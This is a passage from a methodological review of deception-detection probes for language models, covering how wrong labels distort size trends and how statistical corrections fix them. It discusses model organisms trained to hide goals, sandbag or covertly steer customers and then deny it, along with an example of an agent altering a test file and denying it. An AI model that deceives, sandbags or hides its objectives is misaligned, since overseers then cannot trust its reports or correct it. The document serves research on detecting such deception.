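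Researchers should also give every probe the same number of training labels, counted after filtering. At MASK's rates, 1,000 questions would leave 313 labels for a 0.5B model and 724 for a 72B one. With those labels, Wu and Wei's law for their truth task would predict AUROCs of about 0.52 and 0.78. Limiting the larger model to 313 labels lowers its predicted AUROC to 0.69, so unequal numbers account for about a third of the gap. Even with equal numbers, probes on small models are less well trained because they need more labels, so studies should also plot AUROC against the number of labels.

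Studies should report how many of each model's responses they excluded for each reason, because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer needs a different remedy from one that doesn't follow the instruction. Jayabahu also recommends splitting the exclusion rates by the true answer.

Jayabahu also recommends comparing ways of producing deception only on models that behave alike. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on honest trials scored 0.000 after reward training but at least 0.985 when the model was only instructed to lie. The instructed model also lied less reliably, so the gap may not come from a difference between learned and instructed deception. Jayabahu then compared pairs of models from other families in which both always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals. Probes scored 0.000 on both members of each pair. This removes the evidence that the two kinds of deception differ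 inside the model, though it doesn't prove that they are the same.

### Obeyed and disobeyed instructions

Researchers can compare responses that obey a single instruction with responses that disobey it only if they have enough of both. Jayabahu had too few for this comparison under three of the five wordings. Researchers can get more by sampling the same prompt many times.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did something similar in *Telling FIBS*. They found the questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. They sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times to find one response that followed the hint and one that didn't. Both responses in a pair come from the same prompt, so the two classes don't differ in instruction or question difficulty. The procedure left between 197 and 601 questions per model.

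The hint came from a supposed answer key, which a model might reasonably believe. The team therefore tested the probe on a follow-up question, such as whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. A "yes" to that question can be false even if the model believes the key.

The most complex probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, scored close to 1 on Qwen 3.5 models of 9B and above. Detection was weakest on the two models that used the fewest parameters per token. Since the labels depend on what each model did, incorrect labels based on instructions can't explain this difference, and at least part of the improvement with size is probably real. But each model had its own set of questions, and the probe might be detecting that the answer matches the hint. Small models may also be worse at understanding the follow-up question.

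No published study seems to have scored the same probes against both instruction labels and behaviour labels at several model sizes. Doing so would be the most direct test of how much of a size trend comes from the labels. It would only require relabelling existing responses, and the trend could then be plotted once for each set of labels.

The closest example is *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, in which Hollinsworth and colleagues separated prompted lies from spontaneous ones for two Llama models. Their detector's overall AUROC was 0.94 on the 8B model and 0.98 on the 70B. But spontaneous lies, which it barely detected, made up 9% of the 8B model's deceptive responses and 4% of the 70B model's.

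The difference in the mix of lies can by itself produce some of the improvement. If a detector scored 1.0 on prompted lies and 0.6 on spontaneous ones for both models, its overall AUROC would be 0.96 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger. A study that checks its labels therefore also has to check whether the mix of lies changes with model size.

### When checked labels are wrong

Checking a response against an answer key does little good if the key is wrong, a problem Cooney and colleagues found in the Harm Pressure questions from Liars' Bench. These questions come from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The dataset counts a model's answer as a possible lie if the model answers the question correctly under several harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the prompt makes the potential harm obvious.

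The team first checked WMDP itself with a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse harmful questions. The model classified 20% of the questions as having the wrong answer marked as correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. The model's classifications could be wrong, but the team's own spot checks found a similarly high error rate.

They then had a helpful-only model review the Llama 3.3 70B responses in the Harm Pressure data. It disagreed with the answer marked as correct for 13% of the responses labelled "honest" and 34% of those labelled "lying". If every disagreement meant a wrong label, and the errors were random, a perfect lie detector would score

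1 − (0.13 + 0.34)/2 ≈ 0.77

A probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.71. A researcher who didn't know about the errors might conclude that it was mediocre.

The lie labels may be less affected than this suggests, because the reviewer judged the answer key and not the labels. Suppose the key wrongly lists B as the answer, and Llama gives B under every harmless phrasing, so it apparently believes B. If it then switches to C to avoid helping with a weapon, it has lied about its belief, and the label "lying" is correct even if C is the right answer.

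Still, the higher disagreement rate among the "lies" is worrying, because some of them may not be attempts to deceive. Llama may be less sure of its answer when a question is flawed, so a change of wording alone could make it switch. Repeating the harmless question many times would help find these cases, since a model that is unsure will probably change its answer there too.

Cooney and colleagues also audited the labels from a version of the test that another team had run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reviewer flagged 15 questions as possibly ambiguous but called only one label wrong, and Cooney and colleagues disagreed with that judgment. The design can therefore produce much cleaner labels, though it isn't clear whether these were cleaner because Claude answered more consistently or because the questions were better selected.

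Labels fixed by the text need audits too. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their FIBS dataset are wrong, which would lower a perfect detector's score by less than one point. But they used Claude Fable 5's judgments as the standard, so the estimate leaves out any mistakes that Claude shares with the original labels.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle belief

Even a correct record of the model's output may not show that it lied. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to inferring what an animal believes. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have planned to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One test would be whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to a user called Alice may be producing the reply it learned, without intending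 to mislead her.

Researchers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming that it wants food or safety. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in a chat its actions are mostly just further statements. Agents may provide better evidence because they act as well as talk. For example, if an agent changes a test file and then denies having touched it, the record of the change contradicts the denial.

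Role-play makes the problem harder. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK's system prompts looked like ones from real use. All except Gemma 3 27B rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses about who had written the MASK prompts often named an AI safety or machine learning researcher.

Larger and newer models were generally the least convinced that the prompts were realistic. If a model plays along with a scene it takes to be fiction, its false statements may not be lies. Belief labels would then become less accurate as models become more capable, whereas instruction labels are usually less accurate for smaller models. It is unclear how often models play along in this way, because they may not consider whether a prompt is realistic until someone asks. But researchers can't assume that a large model's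 labels are better just because it follows instructions more reliably.

Researchers can check a belief label by asking the model afterwards. Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o's responses to MASK, removed the pressure to lie and asked the model whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the labels, provided the model can report on itself accurately.

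Some models can't reliably answer questions about themselves. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about goals and training to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely confessed on four of them, saying, for example, that it had a hidden objective. On 11 further questions about sandbagging, Llama 3.3 70B gave three false confessions and Llama 3.1 8B gave six, while Gemma 3 27B and two GPT-OSS models gave none.

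A version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to pursue a hidden objective did no better. It said it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". It also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world.

Labels based on such answers would be wrong for reasons unrelated to the probe. The error rate may also vary with model size, as the two Llama models suggest, although GPT-OSS-20B did better than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Running the same questions on an untrained version of each model would show how often to expect false confessions.

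Written reasoning is often better evidence, because a model may state the true answer and its plan to hide it. But if researchers rely only on the reasoning, they will label every lie that it doesn't mention as honest. A probe that does well on those labels may have learned to detect talk about deception. The labels may also get worse as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

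### Hidden beliefs in model organisms

When researchers train a model to keep a secret, they know what they taught it, but the model may not believe it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about. The creators of three families had tested only the behaviour. One of those groups wrote that its sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

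A better test is whether the hidden belief affects tasks that don't mention it. Some organisms are trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues asked them to translate sentences into languages such as French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. An earlier organism of this kind still assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time. The team's own gender organisms used the intended gender 60% of the time on one base model and 78% on another. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't score 100%, because it could often give a reasonable answer without using the belief.

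The team then selected lies in which the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also favours detectors that read the reasoning. Their judge model did best on these organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and they say the selection partly explains this. The problem is hard to avoid because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only include lies they have some way of detecting.

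In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues retested seven of these organisms and added one. Their probes distinguished false denials of a model's real goal from true denials of goals it didn't have, with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms and slightly above 0.8 on the two gender organisms. Cooney and colleagues' probes had a median AUROC of only 0.75 on their organisms. The new scores suggest that most of the labels were sound and that the earlier probes had missed a real signal. However, the new test again included only lies that a monitor could recognise from the reasoning.

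The maths sandbagger was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was probably working and that, when asked, the model didn't believe it was a sandbagger. When they put an example of its sandbagging into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

That result could also mean that the probe missed a real lie before the example was added and caught an easier one afterwards. Once the example is in the conversation, the model's denial contradicts earlier text, which is the kind of falsehood the probe was trained to detect. Cooney and colleagues found that the sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, so they had some access to the behaviour while doing maths, though they may have lacked it when answering questions about themselves.

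Hollinsworth and colleagues added an organism that shows how much context can matter. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a threshold with a 2% false alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users. The team suggests that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when talking to a free user. That could be right, but a probe that failed to work with free users would give the same result. Researchers who use a probe's low score as evidence that a belief is absent can't also use those cases to show that the probe works.

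## Statistical corrections for noisy labels

Checking every response takes a lot of work, but researchers can estimate how often each model followed its instructions from a few hundred checks. They can then use that rate to correct a probe's score or the way they train the probe.

### Correcting the score

Solving the bias formula for the true AUROC gives

true AUROC = ½ + (measured AUROC − ½)/(1 − α − β)

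If the model never lies under the honest prompt, the denominator is the compliance rate, d. A small model with a measured AUROC of 0.68 and d = 0.40 therefore has a true AUROC of 0.50 + 0.18/0.40, or 0.95.

The answer depends heavily on d. If the researcher misjudges it as 0.45, the formula returns 0.90, and at 0.35 it returns an impossible 1.01. Dividing by d also magnifies sampling error, so a standard error of 0.02 in the measured score grows to 0.05. The uncertainty in d comes on top of this:

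(standard error)² ≈ (error of measured score/d)² + ((measured score − ½)/d² × error of d)²

If d comes from 100 checked responses, its standard error is 0.049, and the corrected score's standard error rises to 0.074. For a large model with a measured score of 0.93 and d = 0.95, 100 checks give a corrected score with a standard error of only 0.023. The two corrected scores are equal, but the difference between them has a 95% margin of about 0.15, which rules out the original gap of 0.25 but not a real difference of 0.10. An error in d changes the small model's corrected score more, so to measure the difference as precisely as possible, a researcher with 200 checks would use about 170 of them on the small model.

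Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the same correction for AUROC and a similar one for each threshold. When the honest class is clean, it becomes

true recall = (measured recall − (1 − d) × false-positive rate)/d

At d = 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a measured recall of 32.6% becomes 80% after correction. The corrections were tested on 12 standard datasets with up to a quarter of the positive class deliberately mislabelled, and reportedly worked well.

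All these formulas assume that a truthful answer to a "lie" prompt scores like any other honest answer. An impossible corrected result can show that this assumption is wrong. For example, correcting the scores of Kumar's Gemma probes would give values of at least 1.20, above the maximum of 1.

Smaller violations are harder to notice. A probe might rank lies above honest answers 85% of the time on both models, but also react slightly to the prompt, so that it ranks truthful answers given despite an instruction to lie above honest answers 55% of the time. The corrected scores are 0.93 for the small model and 0.85 for the large one. Both scores look plausible, so detection appears to get worse with size, although it is the same on both models.

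### When the grader makes mistakes

If another language model does the checking, its errors affect d. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of real lies that the grader calls lies, and specificity is the share of honest answers that it calls honest. The grader's count mixes correct detections with false alarms:

share called lies = sensitivity × d + (1 − specificity)(1 − d)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

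d = (share called lies + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. If the small model lies in 40% of its responses and the large model in 95%, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would label 39% and 86% of them as lies. A researcher who corrected the AUROCs with the grader's rates would get 0.96 and 1.00, a false improvement of four points.

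The estimator needs hand labels to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and its results are unreliable when there are few of them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a case in which specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 checked rows for each of two conditions. After correction, the interval for the difference ran from −0.146 to 0.197, which is too wide to show which condition had the higher rate.

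According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), when a grader misses most failures, a measured failure rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. The paper also warns against measuring a grader's sensitivity on one unit of analysis and applying it to another. A probe study therefore can't use the share of dishonest conversations a grader catches as an estimate of the share of individual lies it catches.

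Researchers can carry the grader's uncertainty into the final result by resampling. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 positive pairs and 91 of 94 negative ones. The team repeated four steps 10,000 times:

- resample the papers in the study
- recalculate the share of pairs that the grader called positive
- draw new values for sensitivity and specificity, based on the 70 and 94 checked pairs
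- apply the correction

The interval is the middle 95% of the results. A probe study could resample questions instead of papers and add a last step that corrects the AUROC.

Reusing one set of hand labels for every model is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the grader makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Small models write more confused answers, which are probably harder to grade. If the grader's specificity is 0.95 on the large model but 0.85 on the small one, it labels 45% of the small model's responses as lies. Correcting this with the large model's specificity gives d = 0.47 instead of 0.40, which makes the small model's AUROC 0.88 instead of 0.95. A study therefore needs some hand labels for each model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing them between positive and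 negative examples to make the confidence interval as short as possible.

### Combining a few checks with many unchecked responses

Prediction-powered inference uses the same ingredients in a different way. It starts from the grader's average on the unchecked responses, then adds the average amount by which the hand labels differ from the grader's on the checked ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form, which for a compliance rate is

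d = λ × (grader's rate on unchecked) + (hand-labelled rate − λ × grader's rate on checked)

The constant λ sets how much weight the grader gets. At zero, the estimate uses only the hand labels.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 responses to the "lie" prompt, people check 200. The grader labels 46% of the unchecked responses and 45% of the checked ones as lies, while people label 39% of the checked ones as lies. With λ = 1, the estimated lie rate is 0.46 + 0.39 − 0.45 = 0.40. If the grader and the people disagree on 10% of responses, the standard error is 0.025, compared with 0.034 for the 200 hand labels alone. Reaching a standard error of 0.025 with hand labels alone would take about 380 of them.

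Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that prediction-powered confidence intervals are valid whatever algorithm makes the predictions. A bad grader therefore makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the grader's weight, λ, from the data, so that a useless grader gets little weight. If the researchers must also train the grader on the hand-labelled responses, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives narrower intervals than setting aside half the labels for training.

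The instruction label can't substitute for the grader here. It is the same for every response to the "lie" prompt, so it contains no information about which responses are lies.

The method can also estimate a probe's performance directly. At a fixed threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of responses that are lies the probe flags, divided by the share that are lies. The method can estimate both shares because they are averages. AUROC takes more work because it is an average over pairs of responses. In both cases, the hand-checked sample includes real disobedient answers and the probe's scores on them. The estimate therefore stays correct even if the probe's scores depend on the prompt, unlike the simple score correction.

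The method requires people to check a random sample of each model's responses. If they check only the responses that are easy to judge, the adjustment will be wrong for the rest.

### Training on noisy labels

The methods so far correct a finished probe's score. Others try to train a better probe despite the wrong labels.

#### Loss correction

Training adjusts a probe to minimise a loss, a penalty for each wrong or uncertain prediction. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to change the loss so that the wrong labels cancel out on average. Write ℓ(lie) for the penalty if the correct label is "lie" and ℓ(honest) for the penalty if it is "honest". The flip rates are ρ₊, the share of real lies labelled "honest", and ρ₋, the share of honest answers labelled "lie". The corrected penalties are

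- labelled "lie": [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ(lie) − ρ₊ℓ(honest)]/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)
- labelled "honest": [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ(honest) − ρ₋ℓ(lie)]/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

With equal numbers of the two prompts, d = 0.40 and no lies under the honest prompt, ρ₊ is zero and ρ₋ is 0.375. Responses labelled "lie" keep their ordinary penalty, while those labelled "honest" get a penalty of 1.6 × ℓ(honest) − 0.6 × ℓ(lie). The negative term offsets the honest answers mislabelled "lie".

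Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this to many classes and added a version that corrects the predictions instead. If p is the probe's probability that a response is a lie, the probability that its label is "lie" is

(1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p)

In the example, this value is 0.375 + 0.625p. Training fits it to the noisy labels, and the researcher then uses p. In their experiments, this method worked better than correcting the loss, and errors in the estimated flip rates were the main obstacle.

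Patrini and colleagues also estimate the flip rates without any clean labels, by assuming that some examples clearly belong to each class. If a classifier trained on the noisy labels gives an obviously honest answer a 37.5% chance of being labelled "lie", then the estimated flip rate for honest answers is 37.5%. But this method fails for instruction labels if the activations reveal the prompt, because the classifier can then predict almost every label, including the incorrect ones, and the estimated flip rate is close to zero.

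Even with the correct noise rates, loss correction may do little for AUROC, because label noise that is random within each class leaves the best ranking unchanged. It mainly improves the threshold and the predicted probabilities, so it is more useful for a monitor that has to raise alarms than for a study that plots AUROC.

#### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for finding and removing wrong labels. The researcher first uses cross-validation to get a prediction for every example from a probe that wasn't trained on it. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class among the examples labelled with it. An example labelled "lie" is suspect if its predicted probability of being honest reaches the threshold for "honest". The researcher uses the number of suspect examples to estimate how many labels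 are wrong in each class, then drops the likeliest errors and retrains the probe on the rest.

If the probe assigns responses labelled "honest" an average probability of 0.80 of being honest, a "lie" label is suspect on a response with a 0.85 probability of being honest, but not on one with 0.70. Using each class's average as its threshold helps when the probe is more confident about one class than the other.

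The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. It fails when a probe detects the instruction to lie in the prompt, because the probe then classifies the answer as a lie with high confidence even if the model disobeyed and told the truth. Cleaning the test set with the probe being tested is also circular, because it removes examples on which the probe disagrees with the labels and so raises the probe's score whether or not those labels were wrong.

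#### Robust losses

The standard loss for a linear probe is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is now the probability that the probe gives to the recorded label. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) replaces it with

(1 − p^q)/q

where q is between 0 and 1. Values near 0 give cross-entropy, and q = 1 gives 1 − p. For a label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6 under cross-entropy, 1.4 at q = 0.7 and 0.99 at q = 1.

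The loss at q = 1 is symmetric, which means that the penalties for the two possible labels always add up to the same number, here 1. If random errors flip a share ρ of the labels, the average penalty becomes

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × clean penalty

As long as ρ is below one half, the probe that minimises the clean penalty also minimises this one. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) extends the idea to balanced accuracy and AUROC when the two classes have different amounts of noise. These losses are attractive mainly because researchers don't need to know the noise rates. However, they can underfit, as *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) notes. When a loss gives little weight to surprising labels, the probe also learns little from correct labels on hard questions.

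#### Whether any of this helps probes

Training on noisy labels without correcting for the noise may be good enough. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved in *Label Noise* that training as if the labels were correct is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case, even when the noise varies from item to item. They then trained a linear classifier this way on features from an image model and got the best results so far on a benchmark of mislabelled images. A linear probe on a language model's activations is a similar classifier.

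According to their theory, noisy data also contain no usable signal where the most common noisy label differs from the most common true label, so no training method can repair the problem there. The earlier hard questions are an example, because only 10% of the responses were lies but 55% were labeled "lie". Researchers can fix this only by checking some of those responses.

The largest test on language models had a similar result. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B for 113 classification tasks, flipping up to half of the training labels and testing on clean ones. They compared ordinary logistic regression with probes trained on features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. The autoencoder probes did no better at any noise level. *I Predict Therefore I Am*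 (2025) flipped 5–15% of the labels for linear probes and reports only a slight fall in the correlation it uses as its evaluation measure.

Both tests flipped labels at random, so they don't show how well probes work when labels are wrong because a model didn't follow its instructions. Kantamneni and colleagues normally picked the best method on validation data, but they didn't do this in the noise experiment because the validation labels were noisy too. A study that uses instruction labels to pick each model's best layer has the same problem, and its choices will be worst for the small models. Hand-checked labels may be more valuable for choosing the layer than for training the probe.

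### Matching the noise

Researchers can also add errors to the large model's labels, rather than correct the small model's, until the two error rates match. They then retrain the large model's probe and test it on the equally noisy test set to see how much of the gap between the two models' probes remains. Because they retrain the probe, this method accounts for errors in the training labels as well as the test labels.

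The large model's "lie" class might contain 475 lies and 25 truthful answers, while 60% of the small model's "lie" class is truthful. To match this, the researcher replaces 275 of the large model's 475 lies with honest answers labelled "lie", which makes 300 of the 500 labels wrong. If the probe's true AUROC is 0.95 on both models, the large model's measured AUROC drops from 0.93 to 0.68 and the gap between the models disappears. Repeating the replacement with different random choices shows how much the result varies.

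A researcher can easily match the wrong rate. In the small model's data, 37.5% of honest answers are labeled "lie". If the researcher mislabels 37.5% of the large model's honest answers in the same way, only 29% of its "lie" class will be wrong, because the large model told many more lies. The score then falls only to 0.82, and the remaining gap looks real.

The remaining gap also understates the true difference, because noise shrinks it. If the small model scores 0.60 and the large one falls from 0.93 to 0.68, the gap drops from 0.33 to 0.08, about a quarter of its original size. Dividing 0.08 by 0.40 to correct for the noise gives a true difference of 0.20.

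A more serious flaw of random flips is that they fall on easy and hard questions alike. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of easy responses and 60% of hard ones, and the test set has equal numbers of each. Its true accuracy is 77.5%. If 20% of all labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 66.5%. If the same number of wrong labels all fall on the hard questions, its measured accuracy is 73.5%, because it was often wrong on those questions anyway. A noise-matching test with random flips would therefore lower the large model's score too much and overstate how much of the trend comes from wrong labels.

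*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in an experiment on hallucination detectors. It compared clean test labels with three sets in which 15% of the labels were wrong. One set had random flips. The other two used real disagreements between human annotators, either all the dissenting labels of chosen annotators or dissenting labels picked at random. The table shows the results for a language model acting as the detector. F1 combines precision and recall.

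| Test labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.694 | 0.749 |
| Chosen annotators' dissenting labels | 0.680 | 0.724 |
| Dissenting labels picked at random | 0.651 | 0.707 |
| Random flips | 0.609 | 0.664 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the annotators' errors occur on hard cases, where the detector's errors go in both directions and partly cancel out. The kind of noise in the training labels made little difference. A fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643 with every kind they tried.

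Flipping labels also doesn't reproduce the activations that come with disobedience. The researcher relabels honest answers that the large model gave to an honest prompt, whereas the small model told the truth after a prompt to lie. A probe that detects which prompt was used would therefore score 1.0 on the small model but about 0.7 on the large model after the flips.

Researchers can match the label noise more closely by flipping the large model's labels on the same questions where the small model failed to follow instructions, which reproduces the pattern of difficulty. It is better still to use real answers in which the large model failed to follow instructions. Researchers can collect these by sampling each prompt many times or by using a milder instruction.

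### Compliance as a variable in a regression

With many models, researchers could try to separate the two influences statistically:

score = a + b × log(size) + c × d

If b stays clearly above zero when the equation includes compliance, model size seems to matter beyond its effect on the labels. No published probe study appears to have run this test across model sizes.

The effects of size and compliance are hard to separate because the two usually rise together. In the four-model example, the correlation between d and the logarithm of size is 0.998, which makes the standard error of b about 15 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Four models also provide very little data for estimating the regression's three coefficients.

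Testing more models helps only to a limited extent. Even the 20 that Wu and Wei tested came from only five families, and models in a family share training data and methods. Suppose instead that 20 models were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in their scores around the trend and 0.7 in their sizes on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A score increase of 0.05 for each tenfold increase in size would then be about three standard errors from zero. If compliance has a correlation of 0.9 with size, adding it to the regression reduces this to 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

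When d is estimated from a small sample, errors in the estimate make the regression understate d's effect and attribute part of it to model size. If compliance varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.2 and each estimate comes from 50 responses, about a third of d's effect would be attributed to size. A regression can therefore show a size effect even when wrong labels caused the whole trend.

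The regression can also make the opposite mistake of attributing a real improvement to the labels. More capable models may both follow instructions better and represent lies more clearly, in which case compliance is a measure of capability, possibly a better one than parameter count.

The equation is also only an approximation, because compliance multiplies the probe's margin above chance instead of adding to it. Researchers could correct each score first, then regress the corrected scores on model size, giving less weight to the more uncertain ones.

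The most useful data would separate the effects of size and compliance, either by including exceptions to the usual trend, such as Llama 3.1 70B, or by testing each model under several instructions.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it corrects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score correction | Compliance under both prompts | Measured AUROC, balanced accuracy or recall | Compliance is low, or the probe reads the prompt |
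| Grader correction | Hand labels for each model | Estimated compliance | Hand labels are few, or the grader is barely better than chance |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random hand-checked sample for each model and a grader | Compliance or probe performance | The checked sample isn't random |
| Loss correction | Flip rates | The probe's threshold and probabilities | The rates are wrong or vary between questions |
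| Confident learning | Predictions on held-out examples | Training labels | The probe reads the prompt, or errors cluster on hard questions |
| Robust losses | No noise rates | The influence of wrong training labels | The probe underfits, or errors cluster on hard questions |
| Noise matching | Compliance for each model and checked labels for the large one | The gap between two models | The added errors differ from real failures |
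| Regression on compliance | Many models with accurate compliance rates | The trend with size | Compliance and size rise together |

Prediction-powered inference is the safest choice for a study that can include a few hundred hand checks per model, because it requires the fewest assumptions about the probe and the errors. Score correction is a reasonable substitute when only compliance rates are available.

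### Bounds when nobody can check the responses

Some studies publish their scores but not their responses. Menon and colleagues note that researchers can't recover α and β from the noisy data without further assumptions. But the scores still limit the possible values of α and β.

Jain and colleagues proved that when some labels are wrong at random and the measured AUROC is above 0.5, the true AUROC must be higher than the measured one. If the label errors are completely unknown, the true AUROC could therefore be anywhere between the measured value and 1. That range is 0.68 to 1.00 for the small model and 0.93 to 1.00 for the large model, so the small model's range includes all of the large model's. The same overlap occurs whenever the measured score rises with model size, so a rise alone is never enough to conclude that detection improved.

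Researchers can instead ask how bad the labels would have to be. If the true AUROC is the same on both models and the honest class is clean, then

d of small model/d of large model = (small model's score − ½)/(large model's score − ½)

For scores of 0.68 and 0.93, the ratio is 0.42. Wrong labels could explain the whole rise only if the small model complied at most 42% as often as the large one. The formula also works for balanced accuracy. The Apollo probe's scores on Qwen3 4B and Qwen3.5 27B give a ratio of 0.31, which was already implausible given the judge's score on the smaller model.

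Even a rough lower bound on the small model's compliance can show that part of the gap is real. If similar experiments suggest that the small model complies at least 60% of the time, its true AUROC is at most 0.50 + 0.18/0.60, or 0.80. The large model's true AUROC is at least 0.93, so at least 0.13 of the gap is real, ignoring sampling error.

These bounds assume that the probe responds only to what the model did. If it may also read the prompt, the measured score is no longer a lower bound, because disobedient truths could score anywhere. When the compliance rate is known and the honest class is clean, the probability that a lie outscores an honest answer lies between

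(measured score − (1 − d))/d and measured score/d

with an upper limit of 1. For the large model, with d = 0.95, the range is 0.92 to 0.98. For the small model, with d = 0.40, it is 0.20 to 1.00, so the probe could be anything from perfect to far worse than chance.
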